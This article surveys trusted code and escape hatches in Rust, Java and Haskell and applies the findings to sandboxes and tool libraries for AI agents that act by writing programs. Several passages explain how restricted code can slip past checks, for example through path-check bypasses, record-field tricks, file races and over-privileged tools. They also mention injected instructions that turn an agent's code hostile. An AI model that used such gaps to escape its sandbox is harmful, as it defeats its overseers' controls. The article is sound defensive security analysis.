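# Escape hatches and trusted code in restricted execution environments for AI agents

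## Trusted code, escape hatches and agents that act by writing programs

In a restricted execution environment, a program can run any computation but can affect the outside world only in ways that someone has allowed in advance. Browsers confine web page scripts this way, and many applications confine plugins. A newer use is for AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps. Some agents take those steps by writing short programs for other software to run. A program that could reach no file, network or account would be safe but almost useless, so people write a library that has such access and let the restricted program call it. The restrictions don't apply to the library, so its safety depends on how it was written.

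Rust, Java and Haskell have long had the same split, in which a compiler or runtime checks most of the code and exempts a smaller part. Researchers have measured how much code is exempt, looked for bugs in it and interviewed the people who write it. Their studies document how exempt code grows and fails, but there is little comparable research on agents.

### The trusted computing base

The name for this kind of code comes from military computing. The US Department of Defense (1985) set criteria for deciding how far to trust a computer with classified data, in a standard that engineers call the Orange Book after its cover. Its glossary defines the *trusted computing base* as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. Engineers should design the rest of the system so that nobody needs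 to trust it.

The size of the trusted computing base matters because of a requirement that the Orange Book took from a 1972 planning study by James Anderson. Anderson required that the mechanism that checks each access to data against a list of permissions be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. The Orange Book recognized that many systems would be too large to meet the last requirement, and it defined the trusted computing base broadly enough to cover them too. In a general-purpose computer, the base may include the whole operating system. But the Orange Book warned that confidence falls as the code grows. Where engineers had added security to a finished system, the base spread over most of it, and evaluators had to rely on tests. Tests of something that complex can't be exhaustive, so the standard put such systems in its lower classes.

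A clear boundary around the trusted base also matters, because evaluators need to identify the base's parts and the interface around them before they know what to examine.

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) made smallness part of the definition of a trusted computing base: a small amount of software and hardware on which security depends, as distinct from a much larger amount that "can misbehave without affecting security". In the paper's example, a server must decide whether to grant a request. Gathering the evidence may involve searching databases and contacting distant machines, but a very simple algorithm can then check it. Only that algorithm, the encryption and the keys need to be in the base. Lampson and colleagues then qualify their wording. A component outside the base can do some harm when it fails, because the system may refuse access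 that it should have granted. However, the system must never grant access that it should have refused, a property they call "fail-secure". By that standard, an agent that writes a broken program and gets nothing done has caused a tolerable failure.

The trusted computing base is all the code that must be correct for a security guarantee to hold, so it depends on the guarantee. For example, keeping memory intact and confining a program to one folder require different but overlapping sets of code to be correct.

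### How an agent's program runs

An *agent harness* is the software around a language model that runs its code or tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes one such arrangement. An application's developer registers functions, such as `query_database`. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes a Python program that calls them, and the program runs in a container, a sealed-off environment on a server. When the program calls `query_database`, it pauses while the developer's software, outside the container, runs the query and sends back the answer. The program then resumes, and only its final output returns to the model. This reduces the amount of data the model has to process. For example, one script can look up twenty employees' spending, compare it with their budgets, and return only the few people who overspent, whereas the older method would pass thousands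 of expense lines through the model.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes much the same loop with JavaScript. Each program runs in a fresh, isolated instance of the V8 JavaScript engine, has no direct network access or general-purpose filesystem, and cannot start other processes. It can affect external systems only through tools that the developer enabled in the request. Anthropic and Cloudflare have applied the idea to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* proposes presenting each service as functions that the agent's program can call. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* describes a sandbox in which the framework handles connections and authorization independently of the model's code.

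The system has three layers. The top layer is the model's code, which may be wrong, or hostile if someone has planted instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. The middle layer is a *trusted library*, hand-written code that may use forbidden features internally but offers restricted code an interface meant to be safe. The agent's code reaches files, networks, programs and accounts through one such library, the *tool library*. The bottom layer consists of the compiler, the interpreter and the operating-system sandbox, which are meant to leave the model's code no other way out.

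The trusted computing base includes both the tool library and the layer beneath it. A flaw in the lower layer, for example in V8, might let a program bypass the tools altogether, while a flaw in the tool library lets a program do too much through a permitted call. Anthropic's sample tool accepts a string of SQL, the usual language for database queries, and executes it. If the function behind that tool logs in with an account that can delete tables, the model's program can delete tables too, and the container around the program doesn't prevent it. OpenAI tells developers to check arguments and permissions in their own application on every call, even when the call comes from a hosted program, and to require approval before high-impact actions.

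The restrictions also depend on configuration. The tools that OpenAI allows programs to call include a shell, so a developer who enables a shell on their own machine lets programs do much of what the V8 runtime prevents. The Orange Book, written for older machines, similarly states that a trusted computing base can enforce a policy correctly only if administrators enter the right settings, such as each user's clearance.

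An *effect* is an interaction between a program and the world outside it, such as writing a file. A *capability* is an unforgeable value that grants permission to use a resource. For example, a program that holds only the capability for one folder can use that folder but cannot open any other. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) present research systems, ELBA and TACIT respectively, in which a compiler checks an agent's program against limits on effects and capabilities before the program runs.

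### Escape hatches in Rust, Java and Haskell

An *escape hatch* is a language feature or setting that lets code do what the restrictions otherwise forbid. Language designers include escape hatches because some work is impossible without them. *Unsafe Rust*, a chapter of the Rust Project's official book on the language, gives the examples of interacting directly with the operating system and writing an operating system.

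Rust's compiler aims to keep ordinary code free of *undefined behavior*, program behavior on which the language places no limits, such as reading freed memory. The Rust Project's *What Unsafe Rust Can Do* lists five further things a programmer can do inside a block marked `unsafe`: follow a raw pointer, call a function marked unsafe (C functions among them), implement an unsafe trait (an interface that carries promises the compiler cannot check), use global variables that can change, and access the fields of a union (a piece of memory that can hold values of several types). Undefined behavior is still banned inside the block, but the programmer becomes responsible for avoiding it on behalf of every caller. The Rust Project's *Behavior considered undefined* defines unsafe code as sound only if no safe code that uses it can trigger undefined behavior. More generally, a *sound interface* is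 one that no permitted program can use to break the guarantee. That is a lot to prove, and the Rust Project acknowledges that Rust has no formal model of what unsafe code may do and that its list of undefined behaviors may grow or shrink.

The burden of checking also extends beyond the marked block. The Rust Project's *Working with Unsafe* shows this with a simplified `Vec`, Rust's growable array, which stores a pointer to some memory, the number of slots there and the number of slots in use. Its unsafe code relies on those numbers when it writes a new element. Suppose a new method called `make_room` only raises the recorded number of slots by one. It contains no unsafe operation and the compiler accepts it, but a later write can land past the end of the real memory. An auditor therefore has to read every function that can change that field, which in practice means the whole module, because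 Rust's privacy rules stop code in other modules from changing it. Counting only the unsafe blocks can understate how much code must be trusted. According to *How Safe and Unsafe Interact*, much of Rust's standard library is built this way, with manually checked unsafe code behind a safe interface.

Java programs run on a virtual machine that manages memory for them. The Java Native Interface, or JNI, is Java's long-standing *foreign function interface*, which lets Java code and code in another language, usually C, call each other. The virtual machine does not check what the C code does. In a one-line example from OpenJDK's *JEP 472*, a proposal from the project that develops Java, C code creates a ten-element buffer at memory address zero and returns it, and the virtual machine crashes when ordinary Java code tries to use the buffer. C code can also use JNI to call private methods and change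 fields that Java declares final. The class `sun.misc.Unsafe`, an internal part of the Java development kit, creates a similar risk within Java itself, since its memory-access methods read and write at addresses that the caller supplies. Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold (2023), in *JEP draft*, connect their general policy on such features to two proposals about that class, one to deprecate those methods for removal and one to issue warnings when programs use them. Whoever writes native or low-level code is responsible for its correctness, but under the policy that Inside Java (2024) describes, the application developer must also explicitly approve every feature that can break integrity. Responsibility for admitting the code therefore falls on someone who probably did not write it.

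Haskell records effects in types. A function that reads a file has `IO` in its type, and a function without `IO` is *pure*, meaning it only computes. The best-known escape hatch is `unsafePerformIO`, which runs an `IO` action and returns the result as if it came from a pure computation. *Safe Haskell*, a chapter of the user guide for GHC, the main Haskell compiler, describes three labels for modules, the units into which programmers divide Haskell code. A module labeled `Safe` may not use `unsafePerformIO` and some other features, and may import only trusted modules. A `Trustworthy` module may use nearly any feature, but its author claims that its interface is safe. `Safe` code may not import a module labeled `Unsafe`. `Trustworthy` is a *trust label*, a mark by which an author or user declares unchecked code safe to use. The compiler guarantees the safety of `Safe` code, but the guarantee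 for `Trustworthy` code comes from the author instead, and also from the user if the user has turned on an optional check of which packages to trust.

### The restricted-IO example

GHC's guide illustrates the labels with a plugin system that has the same structure as an agent and its tool library. Suppose an application has to run plugins from strangers, some of whom may be malicious. The application's developer writes a module called `RIO`, for restricted IO, around one definition:

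`newtype RIO a = UnsafeRIO { runRIO :: IO a }`

The constructor `UnsafeRIO` wraps an ordinary `IO` action to make an `RIO` action. The module does not export this constructor, but it does export `rioReadFile` and `rioWriteFile`, which check the file name with `pathOK` before accessing the file. If the check fails, `rioReadFile` returns an empty string and `rioWriteFile` does nothing. The plugin, a module named `Danger`, has to supply a single value, `runMe`, of type `RIO ()`. The application unwraps it with `runRIO` and runs the resulting `IO` action.

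In unrestricted Haskell, this design would fail in three ways, according to GHC's documentation. The plugin's author could use `unsafePerformIO` to perform any `IO` action inside a supposedly pure expression. They could access the hidden constructor with Template Haskell, which generates code during compilation. They could also import any installed package and exploit a flaw in it. Compiling `Danger` as `Safe` disallows `unsafePerformIO` and Template Haskell and limits the module's imports to trusted modules.

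When `Danger` compiles, GHC has checked that it stays within the safe subset, uses only what `RIO` exports, and gives `runMe` the required type. Everything else depends on whoever writes `RIO`. The guide leaves the body of `pathOK` to be filled in with a policy based on the file name, and no compiler flag can tell a good policy from a bad one. A policy that compares only the start of the name would approve a path that leads back out of the folder with `..`. It would also approve a symbolic link, a file that points to another, even if the target is somewhere private. Whoever writes `RIO` must also remember to call `pathOK` in every function that needs the check, because a new function `rioDeleteFile` without that call would compile without a warning.

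Even the export list in the guide leaves a gap. It includes `runRIO`, which the application needs in order to remove the wrapper. But `runRIO` is a record field as well as a function, and Haskell's ordinary rules let any module that can see a field copy a record with a new value in that field, even if the constructor is hidden. Code in `Danger` could take a harmless `RIO` action, put an arbitrary `IO` action in its `runRIO` field, and get a value of the right type that bypasses `pathOK`. Exporting a separate unwrapping function instead of the field would close the gap. With or without that change, the `RIO` module would deserve the `Safe` label it carries in the guide, because it contains no escape hatch. The label describes which language features a module uses and doesn't show whether the module enforces its owner's policy on files.

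Safe Haskell does not protect the machine during compilation, when some compiler options can launch arbitrary processes. GHC's documentation therefore recommends compiling uninspected code in a sandbox or under an account with very little access. It also recommends setting the `Safe` flag on the command line so that the source file cannot override it. The same precautions would apply to a harness that compiles Haskell written by a model.

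### Memory corruption and excess authority

Nothing in the restricted-IO example endangers memory. Even if `pathOK` is wrong, every pointer in the program is still valid, so this is a different kind of failure from the memory errors that Rust's rules exist to prevent.

Memory corruption happens when a program writes to memory that it has no valid claim to. It is a form of undefined behavior, and the Rust Project warns that undefined behavior in a C function affects the entire program, including the Rust code that called it. Excess authority is a different failure, in which memory-safe code works as written but lets a caller do more than the policy allows. The Rust Project's list of things that Rust considers "safe" includes "Delete the production database", along with leaking memory and aborting the program.

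Memory corruption can lead to excess authority, since an attacker who can write anywhere in memory can overwrite the result of a path check. Excess authority does not lead to corruption, however. If `rioDeleteFile` lacks its path check, a plugin can delete files it shouldn't, but the function never touches an invalid address. The distinction is a little less clear in Haskell, where types confine the plugin. A plugin that uses `unsafePerformIO` to open a file bypasses every limit on its authority without corrupting anything.

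The distinction limits what research on programming languages can establish about agents. Most work on unsafe Rust or JNI concerns code that risks corruption, so it applies directly to an agent's tool library only where the library, or the interpreter and sandbox under it, contains such code. A tool library in plain Python may expose the whole disk without using any escape hatch, and a count of its unsafe operations would be zero. Findings about how programmers document, review and maintain code that no compiler checks may apply better, since the author of `pathOK`, like the author of `Vec`, has to ensure safety without the compiler's help.

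### Four senses of erosion

*Erosion* in the trusted part of a system can mean four different changes, each measurable. The simplest is growth, where the trusted computing base contains more lines of code, unsafe blocks or tools than before. The Orange Book expresses concern about this change.

Trusted code reaches many programs through their dependencies. A program with no escape hatch of its own may use a package that has one, perhaps several steps away, so the share of programs that rely on trusted code can rise while the amount of that code stays flat. Almost every Haskell program relies on trusted code in this way, because the Prelude, the basic library that nearly every module imports, is marked `Trustworthy`. To measure this reach, researchers have to follow imports through a whole collection of packages.

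Labels can become outdated as code changes. An author may label a module `Trustworthy` when its interface is sound, then make the interface unsound in a later release without changing the label. An outdated label can also be harmless, as when a module is still marked `Trustworthy` although it would now pass as `Safe`. GHC has a warning for this harmless case, but a person has to read the code to find out whether a `Trustworthy` module's interface has become unsound.

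Some escape hatches are open by default. GHC's package-trust check is off unless the user turns it on, and while it is off, any author can mark a module `Trustworthy` and `Safe` code can import it. By default, version 24 of the Java Development Kit allows native access that nobody has approved, but prints a warning. Inside Java describes turning those warnings into errors as a goal for a later release. For escape hatches like these, the things to measure are the default setting and the number of users who change it.

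These four can move in opposite directions. A team that replaces unsafe blocks scattered across twenty programs with one shared library has less trusted code than before, but all twenty programs now depend on the same few hundred lines. The change is an improvement if those lines are sound, but any bug in them affects all twenty programs.

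## Counts of escape hatches in published code

Escape hatches are easy to count in Rust, because a programmer has to write the word `unsafe` to use one. Rust programmers usually publish libraries as packages called *crates* on a single public registry, crates.io. Since 2018, several groups have counted the crates there that contain the keyword. Java's nearest equivalent is the class `sun.misc.Unsafe`, and one group has searched Java's largest public repository for it. In both languages, far more packages depend on a package that contains an escape hatch than contain one themselves.

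### Crates that contain unsafe code

Evans, Campbell and Soffa (2020), in *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?*, were able to compile 15,097 of the 18,478 crates on the registry in September 2018. Of the compiled crates, 29.4% contained `unsafe` and more than 90% had fewer than ten unsafe blocks. The few crates with huge numbers of them held mostly machine-generated code, such as translations from C.

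Unsafe code was more common in popular crates, the ones other programs rely on most. About 500 crates accounted for 90% of all downloads, and 52.5% of the 473 that compiled contained unsafe code. The share was 54% among the nearly 400 crates in Mozilla's browser engine, Servo, and its dependencies, although many of Servo's developers also work on Rust itself. Evans and colleagues suggest that popular crates more often need extra speed or an interface to a C library.

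The shares in later counts are lower. *How Do Programmers Use Unsafe Rust?* (Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues, 2020) reports unsafe code in 23.6% of the crates compiled from a January 2020 snapshot. *Is unsafe an Achilles' Heel?* (2023) reports 20.8%, based on a text search without compiling the crates. The most recent of these counts, from May 2024, is in the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* and excludes crates without significant code.

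| Sample | Source | Method | Crates counted | With unsafe code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Evans and colleagues | Parsed crates that compiled | 15,097 | about 4,400 | 29.4% |
| January 2020 | Astrauskas and colleagues | Compiler plugin | 31,867 | 7,507 | 23.6% |
| January 2023 | *Is unsafe an Achilles' Heel?* | Text search | 103,516 | 21,506 | 20.8% |
| May 2024 | Rust Foundation | Its own analysis tool, Painter | about 127,000 | 24,362 | 19.1% |

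The share of Rust crates with unsafe code fell by about a third between the first count, in 2018, and the last, while the number of such crates grew more than fivefold. Both happened because the registry grew so quickly.

The share could have fallen without anyone removing unsafe code. Astrauskas and colleagues suggest that newer crates may more often be applications, which have less need for low-level operations, or that a community campaign against unnecessary unsafe code may have worked. The first explanation would be enough by itself. If every crate in the 2018 sample had stayed the same and about 18% of the crates added by 2020 used `unsafe`, the share would still have dropped to 23.6%.

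### The Rust hypothesis

Astrauskas and colleagues also tested what they named the *Rust hypothesis*, a common claim that Rust programmers use unsafe code sparingly, keep each piece of it straightforward and self-contained, and hide it behind safe interfaces. If all three were true, a reviewer would have little unsafe code to read and could understand it without studying the rest of the program.

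Programmers did not use unsafe code as sparingly as claimed. Almost a quarter of Rust crates contained some. Unsafe statements made up at most a tenth of the code in 92.3% of all crates, but at least a fifth in about a quarter of the crates that had any.

The evidence was better for the claim that programmers keep unsafe code simple. Astrauskas and colleagues measured each unsafe block by the number of statements the compiler produces when it translates the block into a simpler internal form, because line counts depend on how the programmer lays out the code. The median was 10 statements, and three quarters of the blocks had 21 or fewer. A block that only calls an empty function twice has 12. But 78 blocks had between 2,000 and 21,306 statements, and most of those blocks came from macros (code that generates other code) or scripts.

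The blocks were also fairly self-contained. Among calls with a fixed target, 52.1% went to the standard library and 25.9% stayed within the same crate. Only 7.4% went to other crates, excluding crates whose names mark them as wrappers for C libraries. A reviewer therefore seldom has to look outside the crate, but may still have to read well beyond the block, as in the `make_room` example.

Whether programmers hide unsafe code behind safe interfaces was harder to measure. Programmers had declared 88% of unsafe functions public, but this figure includes many crates that exist only to provide *bindings*, declarations that let Rust code call a C library or control a piece of hardware, and those functions are meant to be public. Astrauskas and colleagues looked at the crates in which every unsafe function was public. These crates held 274,434 unsafe functions, of which 10,148 (3.7%) remained after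 the team excluded bindings and hardware interfaces. In 34.7% of the crates that declared unsafe functions, none of those functions was public. The team concluded that programmers writing ordinary Rust usually try to hide their unsafe functions.

That conclusion is about what programmers intend. A private function shows that its author didn't want outside code to call it, but the safe functions around it may still be unsound. A trusted library needs to be sound, and Astrauskas and colleagues did not try to judge soundness because that requires formal reasoning about each interface.

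### How a small direct share becomes a large reach

The gap between containing an escape hatch and depending on one is widest in Java. In mid-2015, Mastrangelo, Ponzanelli and colleagues (2015), in *Use at Your Own Risk*, downloaded the latest versions of 86,479 packages from Maven Central, a repository of compiled Java libraries and applications. They found 48,490 uses of `sun.misc.Unsafe`, all of them in just 817 packages, or about 1%. They then followed the dependencies that each project declares. In total, 21,297 packages depended on the class directly or through other packages, which is 25% of everything they downloaded. Only 47,127 packages came with any dependency information, and among those the share was 45%. (The paper prints 47%, but its own figures work out to 45%.)

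One of the fourteen usage patterns that Mastrangelo and colleagues identified is an example of how this happens. Some programmers use `sun.misc.Unsafe` to read byte arrays eight bytes at a time, which can speed up comparing two arrays. This pattern appeared in 44 packages, or 0.05% of the sample, including Guava, a widely used general-purpose library from Google. Suppose a company builds a web application with a reporting library that uses Guava. The application and the reporting library both depend on `sun.misc.Unsafe`, although their developers didn't use it directly and may never have heard of it. Counting every package that depends on one of the 44, directly or through other packages, brings the total to 12,274, or 14% of the sample.

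A practice found in a few packages can affect more code than one found in many, if more packages depend on those few. Eleven packages used the class to change fields that Java declares final, and 7,281 packages depended on them. Twenty-one packages used it to load code without security checks, but only 294 depended on those. Direct use of the class was also more common among packages with many dependents, at 3% of the thousand with the most.

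These Java figures have errors in both directions. Any project that declares a dependency it never uses inflates the reach. The search also missed programs that look up the class by name at runtime, which some developers do because the class isn't part of Java's official interface.

Evans and colleagues traced unsafe code in Rust through function calls, which is more precise than tracing it through declared dependencies. They marked every function that contains an unsafe block as "possibly unsafe", then marked the functions that call it, the callers of those functions, and so on until no callers were left. Some calls, however, have no fixed target. A function may call `baz` on an object whose type is known only when the program runs, and one version of `baz` may contain unsafe code while another doesn't. The researchers therefore ran a conservative analysis, in which they assumed that every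 such call reaches unsafe code, and an optimistic one, in which they assumed that none does.

At least one function was possibly unsafe in 55.2% of crates in the conservative version and 46.2% in the optimistic version. Among the most downloaded crates, the figures were 61.1% and 56.1%. Both versions treat the standard library's safe functions as safe, even those with unsafe code inside, because otherwise nearly every crate would have a possibly unsafe function.

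Evans and colleagues also counted by package and found that 27% of crates had no unsafe code, either of their own or in their dependencies, which leaves 73% with some. The share of crates in this data set that "rely on unsafe code" therefore ranges from 46% to 73%, depending on whether the definition requires a crate to call the unsafe code or only to depend on a package that contains it. The 73% is approximate because the same table puts 35% of crates in the group with unsafe code of their own, while the paper's main count gives 29.4%.

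The table also shows that 38% of crates had no unsafe code but depended on crates that did, so their developers could easily believe they had avoided it. The average crate depended on twelve others. If each of those had an independent 29.4% chance of containing unsafe code, the chance of having at least one unsafe dependency would be 1 − 0.706¹², or more than 98%. The measured figure was 61%, presumably because a few crates with very long dependency lists raise the average.

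In 2024, the Rust Foundation found that 34.35% of crates directly call a function in another crate that uses `unsafe`. This figure leaves out crates that reach `unsafe` only through an intermediate crate. It also can't be added to the 19.11% of crates that use the keyword themselves, because some crates probably belong to both groups.

Astrauskas and colleagues object to measuring reach in this way. They imagine two codebases, one that hides all its unsafe code behind safe interfaces and one that exposes it everywhere. Following calls would mark the functions that depend on unsafe code as possibly unsafe in both, even though the first codebase follows Rust's guidelines. This is a good reason not to treat reach as a measure of carelessness. But reach is still the right measure for the trusted computing base, because unsafe code has to be correct even behind a safe interface.

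### Rust that AI systems wrote or translated

Counts of unsafe code in AI-written Rust mostly come from projects that translate other languages. *AdaTrans* (2026) compares ways of translating 104 C programs. The rule-based translator c2rust, which preserves C's behavior closely, put 97.94% of its lines in unsafe blocks. A language model with no special help used `unsafe` in about 1% of files and in a negligible share of lines. *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026) reports similar results for whole projects, with unsafe lines below 3% for every model on two benchmarks and as high as 3.39% for one model on a harder benchmark. Benchmark programs may need less unsafe code than real software, which often has to call C libraries or the operating system.

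In *Crustify*, Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write Rust bindings for two large C libraries, libgit2 (version control) and ffmpeg (video processing). Bindings have to contain unsafe code, so the researchers counted how much of it users would face. Of the public functions, 1.6% were unsafe for libgit2 and 0.4% for ffmpeg. These percentages exclude functions that convert between wrapped and raw C values, and some methods that the researchers' framework requires to be unsafe. Although the interfaces were almost entirely safe, the project's review agents found and fixed 21 defects that let Rust code trigger undefined behavior.

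Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Anthropic acquired it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Anthropic's Claude models to translate 535,496 lines of Zig, a language with manual memory management, into Rust in 11 days. In July 2026 the Rust version had about 13,000 `unsafe` keywords, and about 27,000 of its 780,000 lines (3.5%) were inside unsafe blocks. Of these blocks, 78% were a single line, typically one that used a pointer from C++ or called a C library.

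Those lines are part of the trusted computing base of an agent harness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 2026. Willison (2026) noted the first stable release of that version in September.

Bun also shows that a raw count can mislead. Zig has no `unsafe` keyword, so a search of the old code would have found nothing, even though Zig's compiler didn't make the checks that Rust's does. Translating the code to Rust raised the count from zero to 13,000, but it also subjected most of the translated code to those checks for the first time. Neither number includes the C and C++ libraries inside Bun, such as its JavaScript engine.

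Much of the unsafe code came from the original program's design. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), a web page labeled "AI generated", sorts the 13,365 unsafe blocks present in May by what it would take to remove them. It estimates that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay, mostly where Rust meets another language. Sumner expects the number to fall as the team rewrites the translation in more natural Rust.

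### Why percentages from different studies don't compare

Java's 1% and Rust's 20% to 30% measure different things, so the gap between them is poor evidence that Java programmers are far more careful. The Java study counted uses of one class and left out C code that programs call through the Java Native Interface. Rust requires `unsafe` for calling C, which is one of the main reasons people use the keyword. A fair comparison would need to include native code on both sides.

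The result can also depend on the unit counted, as in measurements of how much of Rust's unsafe code involves other languages. Astrauskas and colleagues found that 44.6% of unsafe function definitions were bindings to foreign functions, but that only 5.0% of crates contained any such binding. Evans and colleagues found that 22.5% of calls to unsafe functions went to C. All three figures can be right because a small number of crates define thousands of bindings each, and most programs call only a few of them.

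Generated code makes these counts harder to interpret. Five crates accounted for 40.4% of all the unsafe traits in the 2020 sample. Momeu and colleagues point out that a tool that reads source code before the compiler expands its macros will miss any unsafe code the macros produce. A tool that reads the expanded program will instead count unsafe blocks that the compiler inserted, which Astrauskas and colleagues had to filter out.

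Researchers also differ in which packages they include. The Rust Foundation left out about 18,000 crates without significant code. If it had kept them, and none contained `unsafe`, its figure would have been about 17% instead of 19.11%. Counts by package also depend on how developers divide their code. Bun's developers keep their bindings with the rest of the program, while the developers of Deno, a competing program, put the bindings to their JavaScript engine in a separate package. The two programs would therefore be counted differently even if they contained the same unsafe code. Haskell code would have to be counted by module, because Haskell's trust labels apply to modules.

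Even a perfect count would measure only how much code could break a guarantee, not how much of that code is wrong. *UnsafeChecker* (2026) describes an automated search of more than 100,000 crates for misuse of unsafe operations. Manual checks of about 10,000 selected crates confirmed 114 bugs in 83 of them, or less than 1%. The tool looks only for certain kinds of bug, so the true share of crates with bugs is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher to approach the fifth of crates that contain unsafe code.

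Counts can still help a reviewer decide where to start. According to *A Closer Look at the Security Risks in the Rust Ecosystem* (2023), the vulnerable parts of Rust packages contain significantly more unsafe functions and blocks than the rest of the same packages. Counts are less useful for judging whether a review has worked. The first step in Bun's audit plan is to fix functions that are wrongly marked safe, which, according to the audit, will not change the number of unsafe blocks.

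### Counts of the same code over time

To see whether the trusted part of a program grows over time, someone has to count it in the same packages more than once. The four Rust counts in the table each cover a different set of crates, and Mastrangelo and colleagues examined only the latest version of each Java package, so neither the Rust nor the Java data can show growth.

Evans and colleagues recounted unsafe code in the most downloaded crates in June 2019, about ten months after their first count. The number of unsafe blocks was unchanged in 82% of the crates, higher in 10% and lower in 8%. The figures for unsafe functions were 87%, 7% and 6%. This is decent evidence against rapid growth in popular crates. But ten months is a short period, and the percentages don't show how much each crate changed, so a few large increases could outweigh many small reductions. Some unsafe code may also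 have been rewritten without changing the count.

*Tock* (2026) is a retrospective on a Rust operating system for small devices. Over about a decade, its kernel grew significantly while the amount of unsafe code stayed steady. The developers had banned `unsafe` from some of the kernel's crates, and they credit the ban with giving contributors clear guidance.

In the crates that still allowed it, however, contributors kept finding new ways to use `unsafe`, often to support unusual hardware, and then built more code on top of them. Over time, many of these uses became hard to understand and remove. A count of unsafe blocks would not show that more of the kernel had come to rely on the same amount of unsafe code. The developers now think they should have written more shared abstractions around `unsafe`, so that contributors had fewer reasons to invent their own.

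## Studies of defects in trusted code

Researchers have studied how much trusted code is defective by reading it, running automated scanners on it, executing its tests and sorting through old bug reports. In both Java and Rust, many of the bugs they found were in the code that connects the checked part of a program to the unchecked part. But Google's figures for Android suggest that a program with a small unchecked part can have far fewer memory errors than one written in C or C++.

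### C code in the Java Development Kit

Parts of Java's standard library are written in C and C++, and the virtual machine trusts this code completely. In *An Empirical Security Study of the Native Code in the JDK* (2008), Tan and Croft reported that it had grown from 500,000 lines in version 1.4.2 of the Java Development Kit to 700,000 in version 1.5 and 800,000 in version 1.6. The amount of code that had to be correct thus grew by 60% in two releases. Unlike most of the registry counts, these figures follow one product over time.

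Tan and Croft had time to examine only the C code behind the packages whose names begin with `java`, about 38,000 lines. They ran three existing scanners and several scripts of their own, then checked the warnings by hand, which was slow because most were false. One scanner, Splint, produced 3,532 warnings, of which seven pointed to real errors. In total they found 126 bugs, including 59 of types that could let an attacker crash the virtual machine, take it over or gain privileges.

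| Type of mistake | Bugs | Security-critical |
|---|---|---|
| C pointers passed to Java as integers | 38 | No |
| Unchecked errors from JNI functions | 35 | Yes |
| Java memory that C code never releases | 28 | No |
| Code that keeps running after it raises an exception | 11 | Yes |
| Buffer overflows | 5 | Yes |
| Other unchecked errors | 5 | Yes |
| Race conditions in file access | 3 | Yes |
| C memory leak | 1 | No |

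All 126 bugs were in *interface code*, the C functions that connect Java to a C library. The sample also included two complete C libraries, one for compression and one for mathematics, but the search found no bugs in either. According to Tan and Croft, this is because the libraries were mature and many other programs used them, and because programmers who write interface code tend to make wrong assumptions about Java or C.

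The bugs with exceptions, for example, come from the wrong assumption that a C function stops when it raises an exception, as a Java method does. A C function that raises one through JNI keeps running, and the virtual machine handles the exception only after the function returns. A programmer might write a check that raises an exception if the input is longer than 512 bytes, then copy the input into a 512-byte buffer on the next line. The copy happens even when the check raises an exception, and it can run past the end of the buffer. Adding a `return` after raising the exception fixes the bug.

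The most common mistake was storing C pointers in Java as integers. Programmers do this because Java has no type for a C pointer, and the C code converts the integer back to a pointer when Java calls it again. An attacker who can change the integer can control where the C code reads or writes. Tan and Croft didn't rate the 38 cases as security-critical because the Java Development Kit kept these integers in private fields. However, a Java program with permission to use reflection, a feature for inspecting and changing other objects at runtime, can alter private fields. Tan and Croft recommended that the C code keep its pointers in a table and give Java only an entry number, which the C code can check when Java passes it back.

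A tool library in any language could contain the same mistake as the three file races, which have nothing to do with memory. In one, a function looked up a file by its path and later used the same path to change the file's permissions. Between the two steps, an attacker who can write to the file's folder could replace the file with a link to another one, and the function would change that file's permissions without having examined it. The restricted-IO example has the same weakness if another program can change the folder after `pathOK` approves a name and before the library opens the file.

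### What native code does in Android apps

In *Going Native*, Afonso, Bianchi and colleagues (2016) studied how much authority the native code in Android apps uses, but did not look for bugs in it. This code, written in C, has all the app's permissions and shares memory with the Java code, so it can rewrite the Java code while the app runs. Other researchers had proposed moving the native code into a sandbox with no permissions, but nobody knew how many apps that would break.

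The team collected 1,208,476 free apps from Google's store between 2012 and 2014 and found signs of native code in 446,562 of them (37%). They ran those apps in an emulator that recorded what the native code did. Removing all of the native code's permissions would have broken at least 3,669 apps, less than 1% of those they ran. The true number is probably higher, since a test run exercises only some of what an app can do.

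Afonso and colleagues then used the recordings to generate a sandbox policy automatically. The policy blocked many kinds of malicious behavior while still allowing all the behavior recorded in 99.77% of the benign apps. Most of the native code therefore seems to have had much more authority than it used, at least during the tests.

### Rust libraries that call C

The Rust interpreter Miri detects undefined behavior while a program runs, but it can't follow the program into C functions. In *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries*, McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich (2024) combined Miri with an interpreter for compiled C to run both sides together. They tried it on 9,130 existing tests from 957 crates and found 46 bugs in 37 crates.

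As in Java, the C libraries were seldom at fault. Half of the errors appeared while C code was running, but only three of the 46 required a change to the C code. Fixing the others required changing the Rust code that called it in 34 cases and the bindings in nine. In all six crates with incorrect bindings, the bindings were handwritten. In one, the programmer had left out a function's return value. In another, the declared integer had the right size only on 32-bit computers.

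Just over half of the bugs (24) involved access to memory, and most of those broke a rule that C doesn't have. While a Rust program holds a mutable reference to some memory, the compiler may assume that nothing else uses that memory. McCormack and colleagues found a violation in `flate2`, a compression library maintained by the Rust Project and downloaded more than 130,000 times a day. The Rust code passed a mutable reference to a C function, which kept a copy of the pointer. The Rust code then changed the same memory through a new reference, and the C code read it through the old pointer, which is undefined behavior in Rust. McCormack and colleagues fixed the bug by making the Rust and C code use a single raw pointer throughout.

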